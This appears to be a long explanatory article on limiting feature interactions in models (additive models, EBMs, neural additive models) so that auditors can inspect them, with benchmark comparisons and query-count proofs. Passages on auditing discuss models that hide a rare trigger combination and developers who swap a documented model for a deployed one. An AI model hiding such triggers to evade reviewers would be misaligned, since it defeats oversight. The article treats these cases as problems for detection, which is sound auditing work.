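# Limiting Feature Interactions to Make AI Models Easier to Oversee

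## What is an interaction, and why would limiting interactions make a model easier to oversee?

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, such as the fields of a loan application or the words of a sentence, into an output, usually by computing a numerical score. Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other. For example, income and debt interact if income matters a great deal for applicants with large debts and hardly at all for everyone else. Ordinary neural networks do not limit interactions, so any group of inputs, however large, may have a joint effect of its own. Statisticians have long used a more restricted kind of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, and machine-learning researchers have since built neural versions of it.

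Limiting interactions could improve safety by making a model easier to oversee. Overseeability is how far people can inspect, test, predict and correct a model. Auditability is the part that covers inspection and testing by a reviewer, such as a regulator, a bank's internal validator or an outside evaluator. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) argues that neural networks are opaque because their dense connections create interactions among many features that are hard to separate. It considers this opacity a safety risk because it leaves developers unsure which values a model has learned. The paper reasons by analogy from simpler models on small datasets and reports no experiment of its own, so its argument is best read as a hypothesis. The arithmetic behind the argument is much firmer and can be illustrated with two inputs.

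### Interactions and their order

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) ran the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" through a version of the language model BERT that rates sentiment. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own, but together they raise it strongly. The whole sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" dropped the score to −0.96. No single number for "never" can describe its effect here, because that effect depends on "fails".

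For two on/off inputs, four queries measure the interaction (a query is one run of the model on inputs of the tester's choosing):

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This is the two-input case of the Möbius transform, which splits a function into a separate contribution from every subset of its inputs, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains. If the result is zero, switching on both inputs changes the score by the sum of the changes from switching on each alone. For the sum x₁ + x₂, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the product x₁x₂, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Numeric inputs need derivatives instead of subtraction, and *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) gives the corresponding definitions. For example, three inputs interact if the square of the score's mixed third derivative has a positive average. If an input interacts with none of the others, the score is a function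 of that input plus a function of the rest, and is called "additive" in that input.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) writes a model's score as a constant plus a sum of components, each of which depends on a subset of the inputs. The model's interaction order is the size of the largest subset. Order 1 means no interactions, and order 2 allows interactions between pairs of inputs. An unrestricted network with 30 inputs can have order 30.

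### Splitting a score into its parts

The standard way to divide a score among its inputs is the functional ANOVA decomposition (the name comes from "analysis of variance"):

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average score, each fᵢ is the main effect of one input, each fᵢⱼ is what a pair of inputs adds beyond their two main effects, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together. When the inputs are independent, each term must average to zero over any one of its own inputs, which keeps main effects out of the pair terms.

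Let f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. The product is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so its mean is 1/4. With x₁ held fixed, the average of f is x₁/2, and subtracting the mean gives x₁'s main effect, (x₁ − 1/2)/2. By symmetry, x₂'s main effect is (x₂ − 1/2)/2. Subtracting the mean and both main effects from f leaves the interaction, (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2).

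| x₁, x₂ | Mean | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

Each of the three varying terms is always plus or minus a quarter, so each has a variance of 1/16 and contributes a third of the total variance. Single effects therefore account for two thirds of the variance of a logical AND, so even a reviewer who knows only x₁ knows something about the answer.

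Without the zero-average rule, the split between main effects and interactions is arbitrary. The score x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ looks like two main effects and an interaction, but it can also be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which looks like a pure interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this causes problems in practice, because two models can make identical predictions while their components suggest contradictory interpretations. The paper's method takes the table of values that a tree-based model stores for each pair of features, subtracts the average of every row and column, adds that average to the matching main effect, and repeats until every average is zero. The predictions stay the same, but on several real datasets the effects looked very different afterwards, and some contradicted the earlier interpretation.

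The decomposition also depends on the data. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) gives a theorem that the decomposition is unique once the distribution of the inputs is fixed. Under different distributions, the same function can have different shares of variance from its interaction. For x₁x₂ with independent inputs, that share is about 5% if each input equals 1 nine times in ten, and about 82% if each equals 1 one time in ten. If the inputs are so correlated that x₁ and x₂ always agree in the data, x₁x₂ is indistinguishable from x₁ alone, so the data cannot show whether there is an interaction.

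As long as every combination of inputs can occur, the order of a score does not depend on how often each combination occurs. For example, x₁x₂ has order 2 regardless of these frequencies. A reviewer can therefore treat a bound on order as a fact about the model alone, whereas the size of an interaction also depends on the population.

### What a bound on order gives an auditor

Suppose a model has 30 yes/no inputs. A reviewer would have 30 single effects, 435 pairs, and 4,060 triples to examine, and the inputs have 2³⁰ possible combinations, a little over a billion. If nothing restricts the model, its score on each combination can be anything, and Kang and colleagues note that no method can recover an arbitrary function without trying every combination. The model could return the same harmless score on every combination except one, and a reviewer who had tested half a billion combinations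 at random would still have about an even chance of missing the exception.

Now suppose the reviewer knows that the score has order 2. Then 466 queries determine it exactly: one with every input off, 30 with a single input on, and 435 with two on. The first query gives the baseline, subtracting the baseline from each single-input score gives that input's effect, and the four-query formula gives each pair's interaction. The reviewer can then calculate the score for any other combination of inputs by adding these terms, without running the model. With inputs 3, 7 and 12 on, for example, the score is the baseline plus three single effects plus three pair interactions.

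*Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) proves that this count is the minimum. With 465 queries, there are more unknown coefficients than equations, so some non-zero order-2 score returns zero on all 465, and the reviewer cannot tell it apart from a model that always returns zero. The same formula gives the number of extra queries needed for each further order.

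| Order of the score | Queries that fix it (30 yes/no inputs) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 466 |
| 3 | 4,526 |
| 4 | 31,931 |
| 5 | 174,437 |
| No limit | 1,073,741,824 |

Their proof also relies on the classical fact that a score of order d that is not zero everywhere is non-zero on at least one in 2ᵈ of all combinations. Two different order-2 scores therefore disagree on at least a quarter of them. If a developer documents one order-2 score and deploys another, a spot check of 20 random combinations will expose the swap with a probability above 99.6%.

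All this holds under conditions that a real audit may well fail to meet.

The reviewer has to see exact scores to be sure of identifying an additive rule with few queries. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, studies how many labelled examples are needed to single out one additive rule from all the others when only the final yes or no is visible. A rule with n inputs always needs at least n + 1 examples, and the average across rules is at most 2n. For 30 inputs, that means at least 31 examples, and at most 60 on average. But these counts assume that the examples are chosen by someone who already knows the rule, and some rules need far more than the average. The examples needed are exactly those input combinations whose answer could be flipped, with all other answers unchanged, and still leave an additive rule. For the rule "at least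 15 of the 30 inputs are on", these are all the combinations with exactly 14 or 15 inputs on, so the reviewer would need 300,540,195 examples, compared with 31 queries if the score were visible.

The inputs also have to be binary. With ten levels per input, an order-2 score takes 35,506 queries, and with continuous inputs, no finite number is enough unless something limits the shape of the curves. Without such a limit, the reviewer has to read the components directly.

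Finally, the bound has to come from the architecture. The 466 queries cannot establish it, because none of them switches on three inputs, so the product x₁x₂x₃ is zero on every one. A reviewer has to check from the model's construction that no component receives more than two inputs. Observing that a trained model mostly behaves like a low-order one is much weaker evidence. Kang and colleagues observed this in three models with about 20 inputs each, for breast cancer diagnosis, sentiment and question answering. A few thousand of the roughly one million possible terms reproduced nearly all of the variation, and low-order terms usually sufficed. But a deviation on one combination in a million barely changes an average over all of them, and that deviation may be what the auditor is looking for.

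Counting queries doesn't show whether a person can understand the result. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) comes from the model-risk department of the bank Wells Fargo, where reviewers have to judge whether a model's effects agree with business knowledge. For instance, a lower credit score should go with a higher risk of default. In a model without interactions, reviewers can check this by looking at one curve. An interaction between two features needs a surface or a heat map, which people can still read, but interactions among three or more features have no equally direct picture.

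Some experimental evidence suggests about the same limit on the interactions people can interpret. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested participants on graphs of statistical interactions. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

A low-order model can also be hard to read if it has many components. A full order-2 model of 30 inputs has 30 curves and 435 heat maps, and few reviewers will study them all carefully. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites Lipton's objection that a linear model with a great many inputs is not inherently more interpretable than a compact neural network. The objection does not apply to sparse linear models, which use only a few inputs.

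### What the limit leaves possible

Limiting the order of interactions in a model's score does not limit their order in its decision. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each input is 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise. This score has no interactions. But if the model acts only when the score exceeds 2.5, all three conditions must hold, so the decision is the three-way interaction x₁x₂x₃. With 30 such inputs and a threshold of 29.5, the model would act on only one of about a billion combinations.

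An additive model can still have a rare trigger, but a reviewer who sees its scores can find it easily. The score rises by one with each condition, so after 31 queries the reviewer knows exactly which combination crosses the threshold, and an operator can watch a case approach it. In an unrestricted model, the score could stay at zero through 29 conditions and jump at the thirtieth. Access to scores is important because a reviewer who sees only decisions would get "no" from both models on all but one of a billion combinations.

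An additive score with a threshold cannot represent some decision rules, such as "exactly one of two inputs is 1". That rule needs f(1,0) and f(0,1) above the threshold and f(0,0) and f(1,1) at or below it, so f(1,0) + f(0,1) would have to be larger than f(0,0) + f(1,1). In an additive model, the two sums are always equal. With two inputs, an additive score can represent 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules, all except this one and its opposite. The share falls quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 rules with three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 with four.

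Those fractions are a poor guide to practice because most possible rules are useless. The accuracy lost by leaving out interactions depends on how much a real task relies on them. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* shows how large the loss can be, using artificial data where the true function is known and includes a strong three-way interaction. A purely additive model had an error of 0.43 in estimating that function, compared with 0.18 for a model that allowed interactions. The dataset was designed to demonstrate interactions, and additive models fare better on many real tabular datasets.

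### Additive in what?

So far the inputs have been a given list. They are in fact a choice, and a claim of additivity means little until someone names the variables. The last layer of a typical neural network is linear. It multiplies each of the network's learned features hⱼ(x) by a weight and adds up the results:

b + w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

Every such network, including the largest language models, is therefore an additive model of order 1 over its own last-layer features. This doesn't help an auditor, because each hⱼ can be any function of all the inputs, and the interactions are still present in the layers that compute hⱼ.

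The same thing can happen before the data reach the model. A credit score enters a lending model as one number, but it already combines many records about a person. A model that is additive in the credit score need not be additive in those records. That may be acceptable if reviewers understand the credit score and trust its makers. So Sudjianto and Zhang ask for inputs with a real meaning in practice, as well as restrictions on the architecture.

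Spreadsheet-like data often come with such inputs, unlike images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, and a word's effect can reverse depending on the words around it, as the effect of "never" does next to "fails". Seet and colleagues add that the columns of a table have no natural order or adjacency for a network to exploit, which helps explain why models that treat each column separately remain competitive on tables. For other kinds of data, someone first has to find variables in which an additive model would be useful.

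### Four ways to limit interactions

The methods that developers have tried give different answers to that question:

- A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one function per input, and a reviewer can plot each one as a curve, the shape function. The pairwise version (GA2M) also includes functions of two inputs, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this family that builds its functions from many small decision trees.
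- A neural additive model (NAM) has the same form, with a small neural network in place of each function.
- A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its output from those predictions, so that any additivity is over the concepts and not over the pixels.
- Robustness training, also called adversarial training, exposes a model to inputs altered to cause errors until small changes no longer mislead it. It leaves the architecture alone, and any effect on interactions is a by-product, which researchers track with a separate measure called contextual order.

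Additive models, NAMs and concept bottlenecks are designed so that people can directly read a specified part of the computation. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls this model-based interpretability and acknowledges that it sometimes reduces predictive accuracy. Robustness training does not make any part of the computation readable in this way, so if it helps oversight, it must do so by making the model's behaviour more regular.

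The main alternative is post-hoc explanation, which explains a finished model's behaviour without changing the model. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP assign each input a score for its part in a prediction. They work on almost any model, but Refaeli and colleagues point out that they generally rely on local approximations or sampling and carry no guarantee. Even exact scores can hide an interaction, because the Shapley value, the game-theory quantity that SHAP estimates, divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For example, when both inputs are on, each receives a score of 1/2 in both the product x₁x₂ and the additive model (x₁ + x₂)/2. A reviewer who uses these scores to predict the effect of switching off one input would expect the output to drop from 1 to 1/2. This is correct for the additive model, but the product drops to 0.

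## How do additive models work, and how much accuracy do they give up?

An additive model makes a prediction by looking up one number for each input, adding these numbers to a constant, and converting the total into a probability, a price or a count. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the standard formula for a GAM:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is the constant, and each fᵢ is the shape function of one input. A GA2M also has terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some or all pairs of inputs. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up.

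When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, g often leaves the prediction unchanged, so the total is the prediction. For a yes/no outcome, g is usually the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes, so the total is the logarithm of the odds. A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, and adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Koike's smallest example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using three functions of two inputs each. For one passenger, the model starts with a constant of −0.010, and the functions add 0.005 (class and sex), −2.012 (age and class) and 0.097 (sex and number of siblings or spouses aboard). The total is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the prediction comes from the age and class function, which is strongly negative for adults in the lower class. A reviewer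 can see this without a separate tool because these four numbers are the whole calculation.

The link also determines what counts as an interaction. On the logit scale, an input that adds one point does so whatever the other inputs are, but its effect on the probability depends on them. The same point raises the probability from 4.7% to 11.9% if the other inputs total −3, and from 50% to 73% if they total 0. Two inputs that don't interact in the log-odds therefore do interact in the probability, so a claim that a model has no interactions is incomplete without the scale.

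A different link function can remove an interaction. Suppose rain halves the number of bicycles people rent at every hour of the day. Rain then reduces rentals by 200 in an hour that would have had 400, and by 10 in an hour that would have had 20, so rain and hour interact in a model of the count itself. With a logarithmic link they don't, because halving any count subtracts the same amount from its logarithm.

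### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

The formula leaves open how to find the shape functions. The EBM builds them from thousands of tiny corrections, a technique called boosting. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues developed the approach in papers from 2012 and 2013, and the software package InterpretML implements it. The fitting goes roughly as follows:

1. Set every shape function to zero and the constant to the average score.
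2. Take the first input and compute the residuals, which are the errors the model still makes. Fit a small decision tree to them, letting the tree look at this input only. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the input's shape function.
3. Do the same for the second input with the updated residuals, then the third, and so on. After the last input, start again from the first, and keep cycling until the model stops improving on held-out data.
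4. Freeze the single-input functions. For each pair of inputs, estimate how much a function of both would reduce the remaining error, and keep the most promising pairs.
5. Fit functions for those pairs in the same cyclical way, with trees that look at both inputs of a pair.

Each tree in the first stage uses only one input, so all the trees for that input add up to one step-shaped curve. After training, a table listing the curve's contribution for each range of the input can replace the trees.

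The product x₁x₂ of two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, shows what each stage can learn. The model starts from the average, 1/4. The residuals average −1/4 where x₁ is 0 and +1/4 where x₁ is 1, so the first tree outputs these two values. If the model adds a tenth of them, x₁'s curve becomes −0.025 at 0 and +0.025 at 1. The tree for x₂ does the same. Each cycle moves both curves a tenth of the remaining distance to their final values, −1/4 and +1/4, and after 44 cycles they are within 1% of them. At those final values, the model is still off by 1/4 on every combination of inputs, and no further single-input tree can reduce the error, because the errors average zero for either value of either input.

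The pair test cuts each input's range in two, which divides the data into four groups, and measures how much of the remaining error the average residual in each group explains. For x₁x₂, these averages explain all of it. The test is deliberately crude because it has to run on every pair, so it could rank an important pair too low if the pair's effect alternates over many narrow ranges.

An order-2 model can't represent some functions. The clearest case is an exact three-way interaction, such as a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of three coin flips come up heads. Knowing one or two of the flips doesn't help predict the output, so all the curves and pair surfaces stay flat and the model does no better than guessing. Such exact interactions are probably rare in practice.

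### One small network per input

Agarwal, Caruana, Hinton and colleagues introduced the NAM in 2021. It replaces the table that an EBM stores for each input with a small neural network that outputs one number. Gradient descent trains all the networks together, as in an ordinary neural network, and the only difference is that no connections join the networks for different inputs. After training, anyone can plot the shape functions by running each network over the range of its input. A pairwise version adds networks that take two inputs.

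Standard networks tend to learn smooth curves, but real effects can jump, for instance at an age where people qualify for a benefit. The 2021 design therefore included a unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of by the weight w. A weight of 4 then multiplies the input by about 55, so a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. This flexibility increases the risk of fitting noise, which the designers countered by penalizing large outputs and averaging several trained copies.

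Later variants change how the parts are built but still add them together. Koike lists several: NODE-GAM uses differentiable decision trees, Neural Basis Models share a set of basic curves among all inputs so that the model can handle more inputs, and LA-NAM adds uncertainty estimates. None of these changes alters the interaction order. The main advantages of a network over a table are that developers can train it with the rest of a larger neural system and that its separate parts are small enough for some formal proofs.

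### Different curves from the same data

Two teams that fit additive models to the same data can end up with different shape functions. One possible cause is that the inputs are correlated. Take the extreme case in which x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the data, and the outcome equals both. The model

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

then fits perfectly for any value of a. With a = 1/2, both curves rise gently. With a = 5, one rises steeply and the other falls steeply, and a reviewer might conclude that x₂ does harm.

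The general condition is called concurvity. It holds when there are functions hᵢ, not all constant, for which h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … is zero on every row of the data. Adding the same multiple of each hᵢ to the matching shape function then leaves every prediction on those rows unchanged. Exact cases like the one above are rare, but approximate ones are common, and in those the data determine the sum of the shape functions well but the individual functions poorly.

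The fitting method determines which of the equally good solutions the model reaches. An EBM that adds a fraction η of each tree gives the first of two identical inputs 1/(2 − η) of the effect. With η = 1, the first input would get the whole effect and the second would look irrelevant. With η = 0.01, the split is 50.3% to 49.7%, so small steps divide the effect almost equally between duplicates. A NAM starts from random weights, so its split can change from one training run to the next. Koike mentions a variant, GP-NAM, whose training problem is convex, which should remove most of this dependence on the starting weights.

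These models agree on the data but can give different outputs on new cases. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model with a = 1/2 outputs 0.5 and the model with a = 5 outputs 5. Each model's curves accurately show what it will do, which is what an auditor mainly needs, but they are weak evidence about what drives the outcome in the world.

Curves can also differ because the same model can be divided between curves and pair tables in several ways. Lengerich and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with a method called purification, which moves averages out of the pair tables and into the curves. Correlation between features complicates the procedure, because each table cell must be weighted by how often it occurs.

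A GA2M could store the earlier score x₁x₂ entirely in its pair table, with flat curves for both inputs. In this example, both inputs are 0 in 40% of cases, both are 1 in 40%, and each mixed combination makes up 10%. The row where x₁ = 1 has a weighted average of 0.8, since x₂ is also 1 in four out of five such cases, so 0.8 moves into x₁'s curve. The column averages are now −0.16 and +0.16, and they move into x₂'s curve. This changes the row averages from 0 to ±0.096, so the procedure returns to the rows. Each pass leaves averages 60% as large as those left by the previous pass.

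The result is a constant of 0.4, a contribution of ±0.25 from each input, and a pair table with +0.1 where the inputs agree and −0.4 where they disagree. These add up to exactly x₁x₂ in all four cases. The interaction accounts for a sixth of the variance, compared with a third when the inputs are independent. Purification therefore gives a model one agreed description for a given population. It can't be used to choose between a = 1/2 and a = 5, because rearranging terms can't turn one of those models into the other.

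### The cost of leaving interactions out

Koike compared EBMs with and without pairs on six public datasets, alongside two models that can combine more than two inputs. These were XGBoost, a popular package that also boosts decision trees but lets each tree combine several inputs (up to six along any path by default), and an ordinary five-layer neural network. The first three datasets have numerical outcomes and are scored by root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a miss, where lower is better. The other three have yes/no outcomes and are scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

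| Dataset | EBM, no pairs | EBM, with pairs | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (RMSE) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 | 0.512 |
| Bikeshare (RMSE) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 | 56.1 |
| Wine (RMSE) | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.670 |
| Titanic (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| Adult (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.897 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.824 |

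On the three yes/no datasets, interactions hardly matter. Adding pairwise interactions raised the AUC on Diabetes only from 0.829 to 0.831. Even logistic regression, which fits straight lines instead of curves, reached 0.825, slightly above XGBoost. The Titanic differences are too small to interpret because the dataset has only 712 passengers and the scores varied by about 0.04 between test folds.

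On Bikeshare, a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, by contrast, adding pairwise interactions to the EBM halved its error, from 99.8 to 49.4. This is probably because working days have commuting peaks and weekends do not, so a single curve for the hour of the day has to average two different patterns. Even a single decision tree, a crude model, had a much lower error (58.6) than the EBM without pairs. Measured by squared error, adding pairs closes about nine tenths of the gap between the EBM without interactions and XGBoost.

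Higher orders added less on the same kind of data. A neural additive model that allows interactions of any order scored 0.9163 on Bike Sharing at order 2, 0.9180 at order 3 and 0.9295 at order 4, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Going from pairs to groups of four closed about a sixth of the gap to a perfect score. The number of possible components grows much faster. Koike's version of the dataset has 13 inputs, which form 78 pairs, 286 triples and 715 groups of four, and reviewers can't directly plot the triples or groups of four.

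A large number of components makes a model harder to oversee, even at order 2. By default, InterpretML fits up to five times as many pairs as there are inputs, which for Bikeshare means up to 65 surfaces in addition to the 13 curves. Koike's Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) allows only 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs selected during training. Its error on Bikeshare was 66.0, much better than an EBM without pairs and clearly worse than one with them. It did worse than even the EBM without pairs on California Housing (0.589 against 0.550) and Wine (0.721 against 0.698). Restricting a model to a few simple components may therefore reduce accuracy more than limiting its order alone.

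### Against the strongest models

Koike ran the EBM and XGBoost with default settings, which favors the EBM. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, which they selected from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks because they represent realistic prediction tasks. To give the models a better chance, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives for most of them, and also combined the best configurations into an ensemble that averages their predictions.

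The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A model gains points by having a lower error than another model on a dataset, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of having the lower error. A default random forest (an older tree-based method) is set at 1,000. A second measure, called improvability, describes a model's gap to the best method. It is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

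The tuned and ensembled EBM had an Elo of 1,292 and a gap of 14.4%. LightGBM, another package of unrestricted boosted trees, had an Elo of 1,532 and a gap of 8.3%. That difference in Elo implies that LightGBM would beat the EBM about 80% of the time. The top-rated model, a neural network called RealMLP, had an Elo of 1,569 and a gap of 6.4%. Linear models had a gap of 30.6%, so an EBM's curves and pairs close more than half the distance between a linear model and the best method available.

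With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM scored almost the same, at 1,202 and 1,206. Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM. This makes sense if the limit on interactions keeps the EBM's score down, since no settings in the usual range remove that limit. A team with little time for tuning therefore gives up less accuracy by using an EBM than the headline figures suggest.

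Averaging several additive models can create a problem for auditors, because the average isn't always additive. If the models predict a price, it is additive, and its curves are the averages of their curves. For yes/no outcomes, ensembles usually average probabilities, and the result is no longer exactly additive in the log-odds. A developer who wants both the extra accuracy of an ensemble and exact additivity would have to average the models' log-odds before converting them to a probability.

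By October 2026, tabular foundation models had taken the leading places on the leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a snapshot from that month with 99 entries, counting default, tuned and ensembled versions separately. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained on many other tables, usually synthetic ones. To make predictions for a new table, they use its labelled rows as context, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt. *TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's model, which has about 400 million parameters and was trained entirely on synthetic tables. These models have no shape functions, and their prediction for one case depends on all the labelled rows as well as on the case's own inputs.

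| Leaderboard | EBM Elo | LightGBM Elo | EBM gap | LightGBM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, all 51 datasets | 1,292 | 1,532 | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| October 2026, all 51 datasets | 1,254 | 1,411 | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| October 2026, 13 numerical outcomes | 1,150 | 1,515 | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| October 2026, 38 class outcomes | 1,302 | 1,416 | 22.1% | 19.3% |

The leader in October 2026, Kumo-Tabular, had an Elo of 1,957 and a gap of 4.4%. The best EBM entry was in 58th place.

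An Elo rating summarises results against a particular pool of opponents, and the pool had changed, so neither the EBM's fall from 1,292 to 1,254 nor its narrower distance to LightGBM shows that the EBM got worse or better. Another model, TabPFN-3, has a regression rating of 1,867 in Kong and colleagues' pool of 67 entries and 1,807 in the pool of 99. Elo also ignores margins, so a model that is always slightly worse than the others can have a very low rating. The gap to the best does measure margins, so its rise from 14.4% to 20.6% is more informative. The best available predictions improved a great deal in 16 months, so a model under any fixed restriction falls further behind them.

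### Where the cost falls

Averages hide most of what a developer would want to know. Per-dataset scores don't depend on the pool, and those that Erickson and colleagues report differ enormously. Among tuned and ensembled EBMs, the near ties and the heavy losses include:

| Dataset | EBM | Best single method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, heloc (AUC) | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Consumer credit, GiveMeSomeCredit (AUC) | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
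| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.840 | 0.844 | 3% |
| Miami house prices (RMSE) | 9,823 | 7,711 | 22% |
| Protein structure (RMSE) | 4.226 | 2.912 | 31% |
| Noise from aircraft wing sections (RMSE) | 1.935 | 1.074 | 44% |

For AUC, the gap is based on how far each model falls short of a perfect score of 1. The median gap over all 51 datasets is about 7.5%, roughly half the 14.4% average, so a minority of very bad results accounts for much of that average. The EBM was within about 5% of the lowest error on roughly a third of the datasets and more than 20% behind on roughly a quarter. On one dataset, about healthcare insurance expenses, it was the best of all the individual models.

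The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings, she argued that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

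Rudin also gave a reason to expect such results. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. She called these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model in some class whose error is within a small margin of the lowest error in that class. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand, though this isn't guaranteed for any given problem.

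Later work made the idea more testable. In 2022, Semenova, Rudin and Parr studied the fraction of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. When this fraction was large, different learning algorithms tended to reach similar accuracy, so a developer can try several algorithms and treat similar results as a hint that a simpler model will be accurate enough. In 2023, Semenova and colleagues linked large Rashomon sets to noisy outcomes. That year, Zhong, Rudin and colleagues also found a way to approximate the whole set of good sparse additive models, which lets a user search for one whose curves meet some requirement, such as never decreasing. The ambiguity of shape functions then becomes useful, because a domain expert can choose among curves that fit the data about equally well.

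The noisier the data, the less leaving out interactions increases a model's error in relative terms. Suppose the single effects in a dataset have a variance of 1 and the interactions have a variance of 0.25. If noise adds a variance of 4, the best possible model has an RMSE of √4 = 2, and a perfect additive model has √4.25 ≈ 2.06, which is 3% worse. If noise adds only 0.05, the two errors are √0.05 ≈ 0.22 and √0.30 ≈ 0.55, so leaving out the same interactions more than doubles the error.

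TabArena's results fit this fairly well. Whether someone repays a loan depends on events that no application form records, and even the best models are far from perfect on the credit datasets. The sound of a wing section in a wind tunnel follows from its shape and the airflow, and the physical laws involved in such problems usually multiply quantities together. Additive models can also give up accuracy on yes/no outcomes that are highly predictable. In a dataset on airline customer satisfaction, the EBM had an AUC of 0.986 and the best models 0.995, so the EBM fell short of a perfect score by almost three times as much.

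Additive models can lose accuracy even on noisy data, where no model predicts very well. On a dataset about whether drivers accept a coupon, the EBM scored 0.807 and the best model 0.852. A plausible reason is that a coupon's appeal depends on the combination of shop, time of day and destination. House prices raise a similar problem, since latitude and longitude mean little separately, and the value of a location can also depend on the kind of house.

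Rudin's argument therefore holds for a substantial minority of these datasets if "as accurate" means within a few percent of the best, and it fails badly for others. An EBM with dozens of pair surfaces is also much more complicated than the three rules in the COMPAS example, so a near tie for the EBM supports the argument less than it may seem to. On GiveMeSomeCredit, for instance, a simpler linear model reached only 0.841.

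Erickson and colleagues tested all models on the inputs as they came, but Rudin expected developers to study an interpretable model, find its weaknesses and improve the inputs. A developer who noticed the commuting pattern in the bicycle data could add an input for "rush hour on a working day", and an additive model could then capture the pattern without a pair term. But unrestricted models also benefit from better inputs. When Kong and colleagues had a language model design new inputs for each dataset, TabFM's rating on numerical outcomes rose from 2,055 to 2,392 within the same pool, with its weights unchanged.

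## What can be proved about a model with limited interactions?

A proof about a model's behavior can cover every case in a range, including those no auditor thought to test. Some proofs that are infeasible for an ordinary neural network are practical for an additive one. The clearest results concern explanations of single decisions.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software accepts or rejects papers automatically. One possible explanation for a rejection is that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software rejects every paper with these two features. In general, a set S of inputs is a sufficient explanation for the decision h(x) on a case x if h(z) = h(x) for every allowed case z that agrees with x on S. The explanation is provably sufficient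 if someone has proved this for all such cases, not just tested some of them.

The set of all inputs is always sufficient but uninformative, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set. They also have to specify which cases the guarantee covers. In most of the experiments below, numerical inputs may vary by only a tenth of a standard deviation. An explanation then guarantees that an applicant with a slightly different income would get the same decision, which is much weaker than a guarantee for any income.

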